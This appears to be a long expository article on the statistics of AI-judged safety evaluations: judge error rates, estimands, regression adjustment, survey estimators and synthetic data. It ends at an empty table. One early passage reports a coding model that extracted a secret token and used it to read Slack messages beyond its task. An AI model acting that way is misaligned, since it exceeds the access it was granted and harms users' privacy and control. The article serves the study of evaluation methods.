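# Can a misspecified linear working model with real-data summary statistics give root-n inference from AI-judged safety evaluations?

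## What is estimated when an AI judge scores a safety test

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model behaves harmfully, for example by explaining how to build a weapon or by deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. Evaluators send the model many prompts and decide whether each response is harmful. Because human review is slow and expensive, many evaluators give that decision to a second AI model, the AI judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) describes such automatic grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. Most safety questions have no answer key, and *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) states that safety evaluation at scale therefore relies almost entirely on AI judges.

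AI judges make mistakes, and statisticians have long worked with inexpensive, somewhat inaccurate measurements. One of their tools is the linear working model, a straight-line equation that the analyst fits to the data as a computing device, without assuming that it is true. The model is misspecified if the real relation between the variables has some other form. The analyst can fit it without the individual records, using only summary statistics such as sums, sums of squares and sums of cross-products. Under the right conditions the result is root-n inference, meaning that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, n, and the analyst can give it a trustworthy margin of error. Whether this still works when an AI judge supplied the verdicts depends first on what the reported number estimates.

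### From prompt to reported rate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes each step of one such test. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had the new model generate a new final turn. The model could call tools during that turn, but another language model simulated the tools' replies, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to inform them. An AI monitor then rated the final turn on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. The monitor rated 34 of the 54,218 turns at severity 3 or higher, which gives the published rate of 0.063%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run on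 the same tasks, received 73 such ratings, or 0.135%.

The monitor's verdict on a turn is called a judge label. It is 1 for a turn at severity 3 or above and 0 for any other turn, and the published rate is the average of these labels. The language model that produced the tool replies is called a generator, which is an AI system that creates part of the test record, whereas a judge only labels an existing record.

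The monitor makes errors. OpenAI reports that severity 4 has only come up as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor. Flags are so rare that one false alarm in every 1,600 harmless turns would be enough to produce all 34. The flags are probably not all false alarms, because the four cases described in the card look like real overreach. In one, the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. But four examples are not enough to tell how many of the 34 flags a careful reader would uphold, or how many serious cases are among the 54,184 turns the monitor did not flag.

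Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a rate can depend on the strictness of the grading. On harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (± 0.73%). Anthropic calls its grading of this test "deliberately conservative". Many of the responses that lowered the score actively discouraged drug use, but the grader flagged them because they included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have reported a higher rate for the same responses.

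In a separate audit of the same model, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions and Claude Mythos 5 scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic warns that these absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models.

### The estimand and the reference label

An estimand is the population quantity that a study is meant to estimate, and an estimate is the number computed from the data. Safety reports often give an estimate without defining the estimand, a practice that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They study attack success rates, the share of adversarial prompts that get a model to misbehave, and argue that such a rate is meaningful only once the evaluator has fixed a criterion for success, a distribution of prompts and the conditions of the attack. They call the criterion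 an "oracle" because the evaluator usually can't consult it directly during the test. The judge is an imperfect substitute for it. A criterion can also be precise but useless, as in their example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

Here, trained human readers are the oracle. Their verdict on a transcript is the reference label, which the evaluation treats as the truth. The estimand is the share of transcripts in some population that have the reference label "harmful".

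Both halves of that definition involve choices. The reference label depends on a written policy, and policies differ. Alloula and colleagues point out that a request about alcohol may count as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and as unremarkable elsewhere. In their formal set-up a prompt has a safety category and a severity, and the policy maps the pair to "safe" or "unsafe". With a different policy some reference labels flip, and the same judge, giving the same verdicts, has a different error rate. (Whether judges follow the policy they are given is a matter for the audits of AI safety judges.)

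The other choice is the population of prompts. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and notes that the two may differ meaningfully. In safety tests, evaluators often pick hard cases on purpose. OpenAI built one of its main test sets from conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and says that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. Even with perfect labels, a rate from hard prompts estimates the harm rate only on hard prompts. The methods that follow correct the labels within a population, but they do not make the results apply to a different one.

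### Random error and bias

Suppose that 2% of the transcripts in some population are harmful, and that people read 400 transcripts drawn at random from it. On average they will find 8 harmful ones. Another random draw of 400 might give 5, and another 11, so the estimate moves between 1.25% and 2.75% through luck alone. The standard error measures the typical size of this scatter over repeated draws. For a share θ estimated from n independent transcripts, the formula is

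standard error = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

which here comes to √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, people would have to read 1,600 transcripts to halve that figure.

When n is large enough, the estimates from repeated draws also approximately follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), and about 95% of them land within 1.96 standard errors of their average. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be close to 95%. Root-n inference needs both an error that shrinks like 1/√n and a normal approximation good enough to keep coverage near that level. With only 8 harmful cases expected, the approximation is already rough.

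The standard error measures only random error. It has no term for bias, which is the gap between the average of the estimates over many repetitions and the estimand. If a judge consistently flags a certain kind of harmless answer, labeling more transcripts won't remove the error, and the average of its labels will settle on the wrong number. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of measurement theory. They classify sampling variation as a problem of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a problem of validity, and point out that confidence intervals and hypothesis tests address only reliability.

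If the 54,218 tasks behind OpenAI's figure of 0.063% are independent, the standard error formula gives an interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.08%. This is a reasonable interval for the share of such turns that the monitor would flag, but it applies to the share that are actually misaligned only if the monitor makes no errors or its errors happen to cancel.

### A running example

An invented evaluation, which the later theory also uses, illustrates the size of the problem. The true harm rate is 2%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful transcripts, and a specificity of 0.97, meaning that it passes 97% of harmless ones. The evaluators have a judged pool of N = 10,000 transcripts with only a judge label, and a human-read sample of n = 400 other transcripts, drawn at random from the same population, with both a judge label and a reference label.

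Of the 10,000 transcripts in the judged pool, about 200 are harmful, and the judge flags 180 of them. About 9,800 are harmless, and the judge flags 3% of those, which is 294. The 474 flags give a reported rate of 4.74%, more than twice the true rate of about 2%. Although the judge classifies 97% of all transcripts correctly, 62% of its flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same for harmful and harmless ones:

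expected judge rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

With the numbers above this is 0.87 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.0474. An evaluator who ignores the judge's errors would compute a standard error of √(0.0474 × 0.9526 / 10,000), about 0.21 percentage points, and report a naive 95% interval of 4.3% to 5.2%. The true value of 2% lies far outside. A larger judged pool makes matters worse in one respect, because the interval tightens around the wrong value:

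| Transcripts in the judged pool | Standard error (percentage points) | Typical naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 3.4% to 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 4.3% to 5.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 4.6% to 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 4.70% to 4.78% |

A typical naive interval is wide enough to reach down to 2% only with fewer than about 230 transcripts. With 10,000 transcripts, the coverage of this nominal 95% interval is practically zero. The interval is calculated correctly and is valid for the share of transcripts that the judge flags, which is a different estimand.

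Under this formula, a model that never did anything harmful would still get a reported rate of 3%, because the judge would flag 3% of its harmless transcripts. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the judge's rate would fall only from 4.74% to 3.87%, a drop of 18%. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it when the true rate is above that threshold. For this judge the threshold is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%. Serious misbehaviour in released models is usually rarer than that, so the judge will tend to overstate it, but the same judge could understate the rate on a test set built from successful attacks.

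The estimate from the 400 human-read transcripts alone centres on the right value but is imprecise. A typical interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4%, which is too wide to tell a model with a 1% harm rate from one with 3%. The theory of correcting the judge's scores, with a human-read sample or with the judge's error rates, is about combining the two sources.

### What the title question leaves open

The question is whether a misspecified linear working model with summary statistics from real data can give root-n inference from AI-judged safety evaluations. It has no single answer as stated because it leaves three things unspecified.

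The phrase "real data" could mean that real models produced the transcripts or that people determined the outcomes, so it doesn't specify which labels enter the summary statistics. In the running example, the judged pool yields exact totals (10,000 transcripts, 474 flags, and cross-products of the flags with prompt length, language or any other recorded variable), but none of them contains a reference label. The totals from the human-read sample include the number of transcripts on which the judge and the readers disagree, which averages about 12 false alarms and slightly under one missed case in 400 transcripts.

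The example assumes that evaluators choose the transcripts for human review at random. In practice, they may be tempted to choose only those the judge flagged, because the harm seems to be there. In the example, 38% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, compared with 0.2% of those the judge passed. People who read 400 flagged transcripts would find about 152 harmful ones but would learn nothing about what the judge misses.

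The last ambiguity is the "n" in "root-n", which could mean either of the evaluation's two sample sizes, 10,000 or 400. If the labels have the same spread, a standard error based on 10,000 is one-fifth as large as one based on 400.

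## Theory: why a wrong linear model can give valid averages

In the 1930s D. J. Watson wanted to know the average surface area of the leaves in a field crop. Measuring a leaf's area is slow but weighing it is quick, so he weighed many leaves, measured the area of only a few, and used the relation between weight and area to estimate the average. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, uses a version of this example from William Cochran's sampling textbook to explain why a straight-line model can be wrong and still give a trustworthy average. A safety evaluation has the same structure, with the judge label in place of the weight and the reference label in place of the area.

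### The leaf example

Suppose that a plant has N leaves. A researcher weighs all of them, then picks n at random and measures their areas. The average area in the sample, ȳ_S, is a reasonable estimate on its own, but it ignores the weights. If the sampled leaves happen to be lighter than the average leaf on the plant, they are probably smaller too, and the researcher should adjust the estimate upward. The regression estimator makes that adjustment:

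estimated mean area = ȳ_S + q × (z̄ − z̄_S)

Here z̄ is the mean weight of all the leaves, z̄_S is the mean weight of the sampled ones, and q is a slope, the assumed change in area per unit of weight.

If the researcher fixes q before drawing the sample, the estimate is unbiased for any value of q. Over repeated random samples, z̄_S averages to z̄, so the adjustment averages to zero, and ȳ_S averages to the true mean area.

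An invented plant with four leaves makes this easy to check. The leaves weigh 1, 2, 3 and 6 units and have areas of 10, 30, 40 and 40, so the true mean area is 30. No straight line fits these leaves, because the area stops growing with weight. There are six ways to choose two leaves, all equally likely:

| Weights of the two measured leaves | No adjustment | Slope fixed at 5 | Slope fixed at −5 | Slope fitted to the two leaves |
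|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 and 6 | 25 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 22 |
| 2 and 3 | 35 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 40 |
| 2 and 6 | 35 | 30 | 40 | 32.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 40 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 40 |
| **Average of the six** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 37.4 |
| **Typical error (root mean square)** | 7.1 | 4.6 | 11.7 | 11.3 |

A slope of −5 is absurd, since it assumes that heavier leaves are smaller, but the six estimates still average 30. The bad slope only makes them scatter more. With a fixed slope, the estimator is just the sample mean of y_i − q(z_i − z̄), so its variance follows the ordinary formula for a sample mean:

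variance = (N − n)/(N − 1) × 1/n × the average over all N leaves of [(y_i − ȳ) − q(z_i − z̄)]²

The last factor is the average squared vertical distance between the leaves and a line with slope q through the point (z̄, ȳ). Ordinary least squares minimizes this average, so the best fixed slope is the one it would give if the researcher had measured every leaf, which for this plant is 5. A slope of zero gives the plain sample mean, so the best slope can't do worse than no adjustment. The best slope multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between weight and area. For the four leaves, r² is 0.58, and the variance falls from 50 to 20.8. The argument doesn't assume that area is a linear function of weight.

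In practice the researcher doesn't know the best slope and has to estimate it from the sample. Using the estimate q̂ in place of the best slope q* changes the result by

(q̂ − q*) × (z̄ − z̄_S)

Both factors typically shrink like 1/√n, so their product, the extra error from fitting the slope, shrinks like 1/n. With 100 leaves, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/n is 0.01. With 10,000 leaves, they are 0.01 and 0.0001. The main error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√n, so the extra error becomes negligible beside it as n grows. Lin concludes that in large samples the fitted-slope estimator is about as precise as the one with the best fixed slope.

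The last column of the table shows the bias that can arise in a small sample. A line fitted to two leaves passes exactly through both, and the resulting estimates average 37.4 instead of 30. The slope now depends on which leaves the researcher drew, so the adjustment no longer averages out to zero. According to Lin's formula, the leading part of this bias is of order 1/n and depends on how much the true relation curves away from the line.

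A linear working model whose only covariate is a 0-or-1 judge label is not misspecified, even if the judge is poor, because a straight line can pass exactly through the averages of two groups. In the running example, the line rises from 0.2% harmful among the transcripts the judge passed to 38% among those it flagged. The model can be misspecified if the judge gives a severity score, as OpenAI's monitor does, or if the analyst adds variables such as prompt length.

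### Freedman's critique

Researchers use the same kind of adjustment in randomized experiments. Suppose evaluators randomly assign each of n prompts to one of two versions of a model, A or B. Each prompt i has two potential outcomes, a_i under version A and b_i under version B, and the evaluators see only one of them. The estimand is the average treatment effect, ā − b̄. The simple estimate is the difference between the two group averages. Many researchers instead regress the outcome on a treatment indicator and a covariate, with a common slope for both groups, hoping for a more precise estimate.

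The statistician David Freedman criticized this practice in two papers. In *On regression adjustments to experimental data* (2008), he warned that "almost anything can happen" because randomization does not justify the regression models. A standard regression model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on every subject and attributes the remaining variation to a random error term. In the framework that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923, effects can differ from subject to subject, and only the assignment to groups is random.

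*On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (Freedman, 2008) showed that, in Neyman's framework, regression adjustment can make an estimate less precise, even in very large samples. The adjusted estimate also has a bias of order 1/n, and the usual standard errors can be wrong at any sample size.

Freedman illustrated how the usual standard errors can be wrong with an experiment that compares treatments A and C. A quarter of the subjects receive A, a quarter receive C and half receive a third treatment, B. If all the outcomes have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other and to the covariate, the true variance of the estimate is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n. If the variance under B is only 1/4, the true variance is still 6/n, but the formula gives 5/n. The formula pools the variance of all three groups, so a group that isn't part of the comparison can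 make the standard error too large or too small. When the formula gives 5/n, a nominal 95% interval has only about 93% coverage, even in large samples.

### Lin's reply

Lin accepted Freedman's framework and theorems but argued that small changes to the regression solve most of the problem. Each arm of an experiment resembles the leaf study. Group A is a random sample of the n subjects, and the researcher observes a_i only for that sample but has covariates for everyone. The researcher can therefore fit a separate slope in groups A and B, adjust each group's average to the covariate mean of all n subjects, and take the difference between the adjusted averages. A single regression gives the same answer if it includes the products of the treatment indicator and the centred covariates, called treatment-by-covariate interactions.

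Lin explains the advantage with an example in which the best slope is 10 in group A and 2 in group B. In both columns below, the overall covariate mean is 1 unit above group A's mean:

| | Equal groups | A nine times as large as B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall covariate mean minus B's mean | −1 | −9 |
| Separate slopes: change to A's average | +10 | +10 |
| Separate slopes: change to B's average | −2 | −18 |
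| **Separate slopes: change to the estimated effect** | **+12** | **+28** |
| Common slope | 6 | 9.2 |
| Common slope: change to A's average | +6 | +9.2 |
| Common slope: change to B's average | −6 | −82.8 |
| **Common slope: change to the estimated effect** | **+12** | **+92** |

When the groups are the same size, the common slope adjusts A by 4 too little and B by 4 too much, so the errors cancel. With a 9-to-1 split, the common slope comes mostly from A's data, but the correct adjustment is larger for B, the smaller group, because its mean is farther from the overall mean. The regression then moves the estimated effect by 92 instead of the correct 28.

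To show that separate slopes work in general, Lin considers an imaginary sequence of ever larger experiments that meet three regularity conditions:

1. The averages of a_i⁴, b_i⁴ and the fourth power of each covariate stay below a fixed bound.
2. The averages, squares and cross-products of the outcomes and covariates approach finite limits, and the limiting matrix of covariate cross-products is invertible. This rules out a covariate that is constant or that duplicates a combination of the others.
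3. The share of subjects in group A approaches a limit p that is strictly between 0 and 1.

In practice, the groups should be large compared with the number of covariates, and no outlier should dominate the result. Yes/no labels always satisfy the finite fourth-moment condition, since 0 and 1 are their own fourth powers. A judge that never flags anything violates the nonzero-variance condition, because its label is constant.

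Let a* and b* be the residuals, the parts of a_i and b_i that remain after subtracting the best straight line in each arm. Theorem 1 is that, under these conditions, √n × (estimated effect − true effect) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

V = ((1 − p)/p) × var(a*) + (p/(1 − p)) × var(b*) + 2 × cov(a*, b*)

This gives root-n inference without assuming that the relation is linear. A poor linear fit makes the residuals larger and the estimate less precise, but its distribution still centres on the true effect.

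Lin also proves that in large samples V is never greater than the corresponding variance for the unadjusted estimate or for the common-slope estimate. With slopes of 10 and 2 and a covariate with variance 1, the formulas give a reduction of 144/n for both kinds of adjustment when the groups are equal. With a 9-to-1 split, separate slopes reduce the variance by 87/n compared with no adjustment, while the common slope increases it by 368/n. (A simulation with a strongly curved relation, which belongs with the tests of coverage, agrees closely with the theory.)

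So the disagreement is narrower than it first seems. Freedman had already proved that a common slope cannot hurt precision in large samples with two equal-sized groups. With two groups and one covariate, a common slope can hurt precision only if more than three-quarters of the subjects are in one group, or if the covariate varies more closely with the treatment effect than with the expected outcome. Lin calls the phrase "almost anything can happen" too nihilistic in the World Bank blog post *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*.

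### Sandwich standard errors

A valid interval also needs a standard error that doesn't depend on the model. The usual regression formula assumes that the residuals have the same spread for every subject. The sandwich estimator, also called the Huber–White estimator, uses each subject's own squared residual instead:

(X′X)⁻¹ X′ diag(ê₁², …, êₙ²) X (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of treatment indicators and covariates, and ê_i is the residual of subject i. The formula is called a sandwich because the same matrix appears on both sides of the middle term.

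Lin proves in Theorem 2 that n times the sandwich variance for the separate-slopes estimate approaches var(a*)/p + var(b*)/(1 − p). Subtracting V leaves var(a*) + var(b*) − 2cov(a*, b*), which is the variance of a* − b*. A variance can't be negative, so in large samples the sandwich standard error is never too small, and the interval is accurate or conservative. Researchers can't estimate the excess directly, because they never see both outcomes for the same subject. The excess is zero when the treatment effect is a linear function of the covariates.

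These results hold for large samples. In small ones, or when a few subjects have extreme covariate values, the sandwich estimator can be much too low. Chang, Middleton and Aronow (2021), in *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, constructed experiments with 24 subjects to make the small-sample bias large. In one of them, a nominal 95% interval based on separate slopes had only 76% coverage. They also derived an exact bias correction that leaves the large-sample distribution unchanged. Centering the original interval on the corrected estimate lowered coverage to 47%, but recalculating the residuals and adjusting the degrees of freedom raised it to 93%.

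Standard errors don't account for an analyst trying several adjustments and reporting the most favourable one. Lin considers this danger and the transparency of simple averages the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates. In the second part of the blog post, Lin advises researchers to choose their covariates in advance and to report the unadjusted result even when the main analysis is adjusted. Safety evaluators could similarly try several judges, judge prompts and flagging thresholds and report the most favourable result.

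### Model-assisted surveys

Survey statisticians had worked out much of this theory decades earlier, for more complicated samples. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976), in *Some results on generalized difference estimation and generalized regression estimation*, studied the difference estimator. Let m(x_k) be a prediction of the outcome y_k from the covariates x_k, made by a method that does not depend on the sample. Let π_k be the probability that the sampling design selects unit k. The difference estimate of the population total is

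(sum of m(x_k) over all N units) + (sum of (y_k − m(x_k)) / π_k over the selected units)

The first sum adds up the predictions for the whole population. The second estimates their total error from the selected units, and dividing by π_k lets a unit with a 1-in-25 chance of selection stand for 25 units. On average the second sum equals the true total minus the total of the predictions, so the predictions cancel out and the estimate is exactly unbiased however bad they are. *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction Techniques* (Breidt and Opsomer, 2017) explains that the estimate's variance depends only on the residuals y_k − m(x_k), so good predictions make it more precise. The leaf estimator with a fixed slope is a simple case. An AI judge whose settings the evaluators fixed before drawing the sample also meets the condition on m, and prediction-powered inference uses it this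 way.

Usually no ready-made prediction method exists, so the analyst fits one to the sample. The generalized regression estimator uses a linear working model, fitted by weighted least squares. Because the model's predictions are linear in the covariates, their population sum equals the covariate totals multiplied by the fitted coefficients. The analyst therefore needs covariate totals for the population, not individual records. In a safety evaluation, the totals from the judged pool are enough.

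The cross-products involving the reference label must come from the human-read sample. Under simple random sampling, the sums, squares and cross-products from that sample determine the fitted coefficients and the residual variance, so they are enough for an estimate and a large-sample interval. A neural network or another nonlinear method generally needs the covariates of every unit in the population.

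Breidt and Opsomer use one argument for all these methods. Imagine fitting the method to the entire population, which would give predictions m_N that do not depend on the sample. The estimator that the analyst can actually calculate, with predictions m̂ fitted to the sample, equals the difference estimator with m_N plus a remainder:

sum over all N units of (m̂(x_k) − m_N(x_k)) × (1 − I_k/π_k)

I_k is 1 for selected units and 0 for the rest. With a linear model, the remainder is the error in the coefficients times the error in the estimated covariate totals, a product of two small quantities, as in the leaf example. For other methods, someone has to prove that the remainder is negligible. By 2017, researchers had proved this for several types of splines and some neural networks, but for nearest-neighbour predictions Breidt and Opsomer could cite only an intuitive argument, a simulation and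 an application to Italian forests.

A very flexible method can fail if it uses the same sample to fit its predictions and to correct them. An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, show that the bias comes from the dependence between the fitted predictions and the selection of units. In the extreme case, a method fits the outcome of every selected unit exactly. All its residuals are then zero, so the correction and the estimated standard error are also zero, even if the predictions for the other units are poor. They address this with cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. In their simulations, cross-fitting substantially reduced bias and improved coverage.

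An and colleagues also describe an estimator that omits the correction and just uses predictions for the unselected units. Systematic error in the predictions then biases the estimate, and the interval is valid only if the model is right. Survey statisticians have long argued over this choice between design-based and model-based inference.

### The role of random selection

The proofs depend on how the researchers chose the units, not on whether the model is true. In the table of four leaves, the fixed-slope columns average 30 because all six pairs are equally likely. A researcher who always measured the two heaviest leaves would get the same wrong answers every time, 40 without adjustment and 32.5 with the best slope. Watson had already insisted that the measured leaves "must be a strictly random selection from the whole population".

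The difference estimator allows the selection probability π_k to vary between units, provided that every unit has some chance of selection and the researcher knows the probabilities. Evaluators can therefore design the human-read sample to include more of the suspicious transcripts.

### An outcome without measurement error

The theorems also assume that outcomes are measured without error. In Breidt and Opsomer's framework, y_k is a fixed number that the researcher learns by selecting unit k, and the random choice of units is the only source of error. Lin likewise assumes that the researcher observes a_i itself for every subject in group A.

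If the instrument records y_k + e_k instead of y_k, the same mathematics applies to the recorded values, so the estimate centres on the mean of y plus the mean of e. For example, if a leaf-area meter reads 10% too high, the fixed-slope estimates for the four leaves average 33 instead of 30, and measuring more leaves gives a more precise estimate of 33.

An error in the weights is much less serious. A scale that reads 10% too high changes z̄ and z̄_S by the same proportion, and with a fixed slope the adjustment still averages to zero. Even an erratic scale only weakens the correlation and makes the estimate less precise, as long as the researcher records one weight per leaf and uses it in both averages. An AI judge can therefore make many mistakes without biasing the result if its label is the covariate, but not if it is the outcome.

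Suppose the evaluators in the running example regress the judge labels on prompt length and language, use the most careful adjustment available, and calculate sandwich standard errors. Their estimate will still centre on the judge's flag rate of 4.74% rather than the true rate of 2%.

Randomization doesn't remove the problem from comparisons either. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 2%, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from each. If it passes 97% of the first model's harmless responses but only 95% of the second's, the expected flag rates are 4.74% and 6.70%. In a large enough experiment, Lin's method, applied correctly, would give a narrow interval around a difference of 1.96 percentage points between two equally safe models.

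## Theory: generated records combined with summary statistics from real data

A generator can produce test records much faster than people can read them, so an evaluation could easily include a million. Whether they make the result more precise depends on how the analyst uses them. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two uses. An analyst can treat generated records as if they were real, but then the result is only as accurate as the generator. Or the analyst can base the estimate on real data and use the generated records as an aid. The error then typically shrinks at the same rate as with the real data alone, and the benefit is a smaller variance.

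Most of this theory comes from work on privacy. A hospital that can't release patient records may release artificial ones that resemble them. An AI developer that can't release its users' conversations is in a similar position.

### Generated records treated as real

Artificial data lose information even when the generator has exactly the right form. *One Step to Efficient Synthetic Data* (Awan and Cai, 2020) gives a simple example. Someone averages n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, then draws n artificial measurements from a normal distribution centred on that average. The average of the artificial data has variance 2/n, twice that of the real average, because its own sampling error adds to the sampling error in the real average. Awan and Cai prove that the same doubling occurs in a wide class of parametric models, which are models with a fixed formula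 and a limited number of unknown constants.

The error still shrinks like 1/√n, so the analyst can correct the standard error. With m generated records, the variance is proportional to 1/m + 1/n. The usual standard error includes only the 1/m term, so the analyst needs to multiply it by √(1 + m/n), a correction Raab and colleagues proposed in 2016. Suppose evaluators fit such a generator to 400 human-read transcripts with a 2% harm rate and draw 10,000 new records. The uncorrected standard error is 0.14 percentage points. Multiplying it by √26, or about 5.1, gives 0.71 points, slightly worse than the 0.70 points from the 400 transcripts alone.

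Neural-network generators have a more serious problem. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) simulated patient data with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They trained several generators on samples of 50 to 5,000 patients, generated as many artificial patients as there were real ones, and repeated this 200 times at each sample size. They then estimated the exponent a, assuming the standard error shrinks like 1/nᵃ. Root-n inference needs a = 0.5. In the table, Synthpop is a package that fits a chain of conventional regression models. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

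| Estimated quantity | Real data | Synthpop | CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean biomarker level | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share receiving therapy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Share who died | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Using a hundred times as many patients makes the error ten times smaller if the exponent is 0.5, but only 2.4 times smaller if it is 0.19. The usual standard error formula assumes 0.5, so it becomes less accurate as the sample grows. For mean age with CTGAN, the formula's standard error was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000.

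A normal exponent doesn't guarantee a good estimate either, because estimates can converge at the usual speed on the wrong value. This happened for the effect of therapy on death. The CTGAN exponent was 0.51, but at 5,000 patients the average estimate was still close to zero, although the true effect was not.

The √(1 + m/n) correction can't repair this. In a test on census data, Decruyenaere and colleagues drew samples of 5,000 people from a population of 45,222. With Synthpop, nominal 95% intervals for mean age had 83.5% coverage, and the correction raised coverage to 95%. With CTGAN at its default settings, coverage was 12% before the correction and 13% after.

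They attribute the slow convergence to regularization, which keeps a flexible model from memorizing its training data. Training balances bias against variance for some overall criterion, such as prediction error, and that balance is generally not the right one for a particular average or regression coefficient. They didn't test large language models but expect the same problem there, because the argument applies to any generator trained this way.

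### The generator's own error

For a simple average, three errors separate the generated data from the truth:

generated average − true mean = (generated average − generator's mean) + (generator's mean − real average) + (real average − true mean)

The generator's mean is the value that an unlimited number of generated records would average to. The first error shrinks like 1/√m and the last like 1/√n. The middle error depends on how well the generator has learned the distribution, so it need not shrink like 1/√n, and generating more records doesn't change it.

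*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general expansion that also covers regression coefficients, and attributes the slow convergence to the term that corresponds to the middle error. An average is easy to correct. The data holder draws a very large generated sample to find the generator's mean, then shifts every generated value by the difference between the real average and that mean. In the paper's simulations, this raised the exponent for mean age from 0.01 to 0.50 with CTGAN and from 0.21 to 0.47 with TVAE, another neural-network generator. For a regression coefficient, the exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.43 with CTGAN and from 0.09 to 0.46 with TVAE.

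After the shift, the variance is again proportional to 1/m + 1/n. An unlimited number of generated records would reproduce the average of the real ones. This is useful to an outsider who can't see the real data, but an evaluator who has the real average could report it directly.

The shift also requires access to both the generator and the original records, and the data holder must know in advance which quantity the outsider wants to estimate. Awan and Cai instead adjust a parametric generator so that an estimate from the generated data almost exactly equals the one from the real data. This restores the original precision if the parametric model is correct. Both methods transfer a summary of the real data to the generated data.

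### The estimator of Keret and Shojaie

In Keret and Shojaie (2025), in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, the outsider needs less. A data centre trains one general-purpose generator and releases generated records together with two sets of totals from the n real records. The outsider wants the coefficients of a generalized linear model, which relates the average outcome to a weighted sum of covariates through a fixed curve μ:

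average outcome given x = μ(x′β)

Here x is the list of a record's covariates, starting with a constant 1, and β is the list of coefficients. Logistic regression, for yes/no outcomes, uses μ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which lies between 0 and 1. Poisson regression, for counts, uses μ(t) = eᵗ.

The released totals are X′X, which holds the sums, sums of squares and cross-products of the covariates, and X′y, which holds the cross-products of the covariates with the outcome. If the outcome is a reference label, the first entry of X′y is the number of harmful transcripts, and each other entry is the total of one covariate over those transcripts.

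These totals aren't enough to fit a logistic regression, because the curve μ has to be evaluated at each record's covariates. They are enough for a straight line. The least-squares coefficients are b̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′y, and they satisfy

sum over real records of xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ′b̂) = 0

Someone with the real records could also calculate the logistic coefficients β̂ by maximum likelihood, which means solving

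sum over real records of xᵢ(yᵢ − μ(xᵢ′β̂)) = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates the outcomes:

sum over real records of xᵢ(xᵢ′b̂ − μ(xᵢ′β̂)) = 0

The line and the curve may give different predictions for almost every record, but their differences cancel in total and in every cross-product with a covariate. Keret and Shojaie use this relation to recover the curve from the line. They replace the real covariates with the generated ones, x̃ⱼ, and look for the β that solves

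average over generated records of x̃ⱼ(x̃ⱼ′b̂ − μ(x̃ⱼ′β)) = 0

The solution, β̃, is the estimate. The equation doesn't use the generated outcomes, so the generator only has to supply a realistic set of covariates. It doesn't have to learn how the outcome depends on them, which is usually the hardest part.

### A small example

Suppose that the only covariate is a judge's severity score of 0, 1 or 2, and that a logistic curve with intercept −4 and slope 2 gives the true harm rate at each score. These invented numbers show how the cancellation works in a large sample:

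| Severity score | Share of transcripts | True harm rate | Straight line | Line minus true rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
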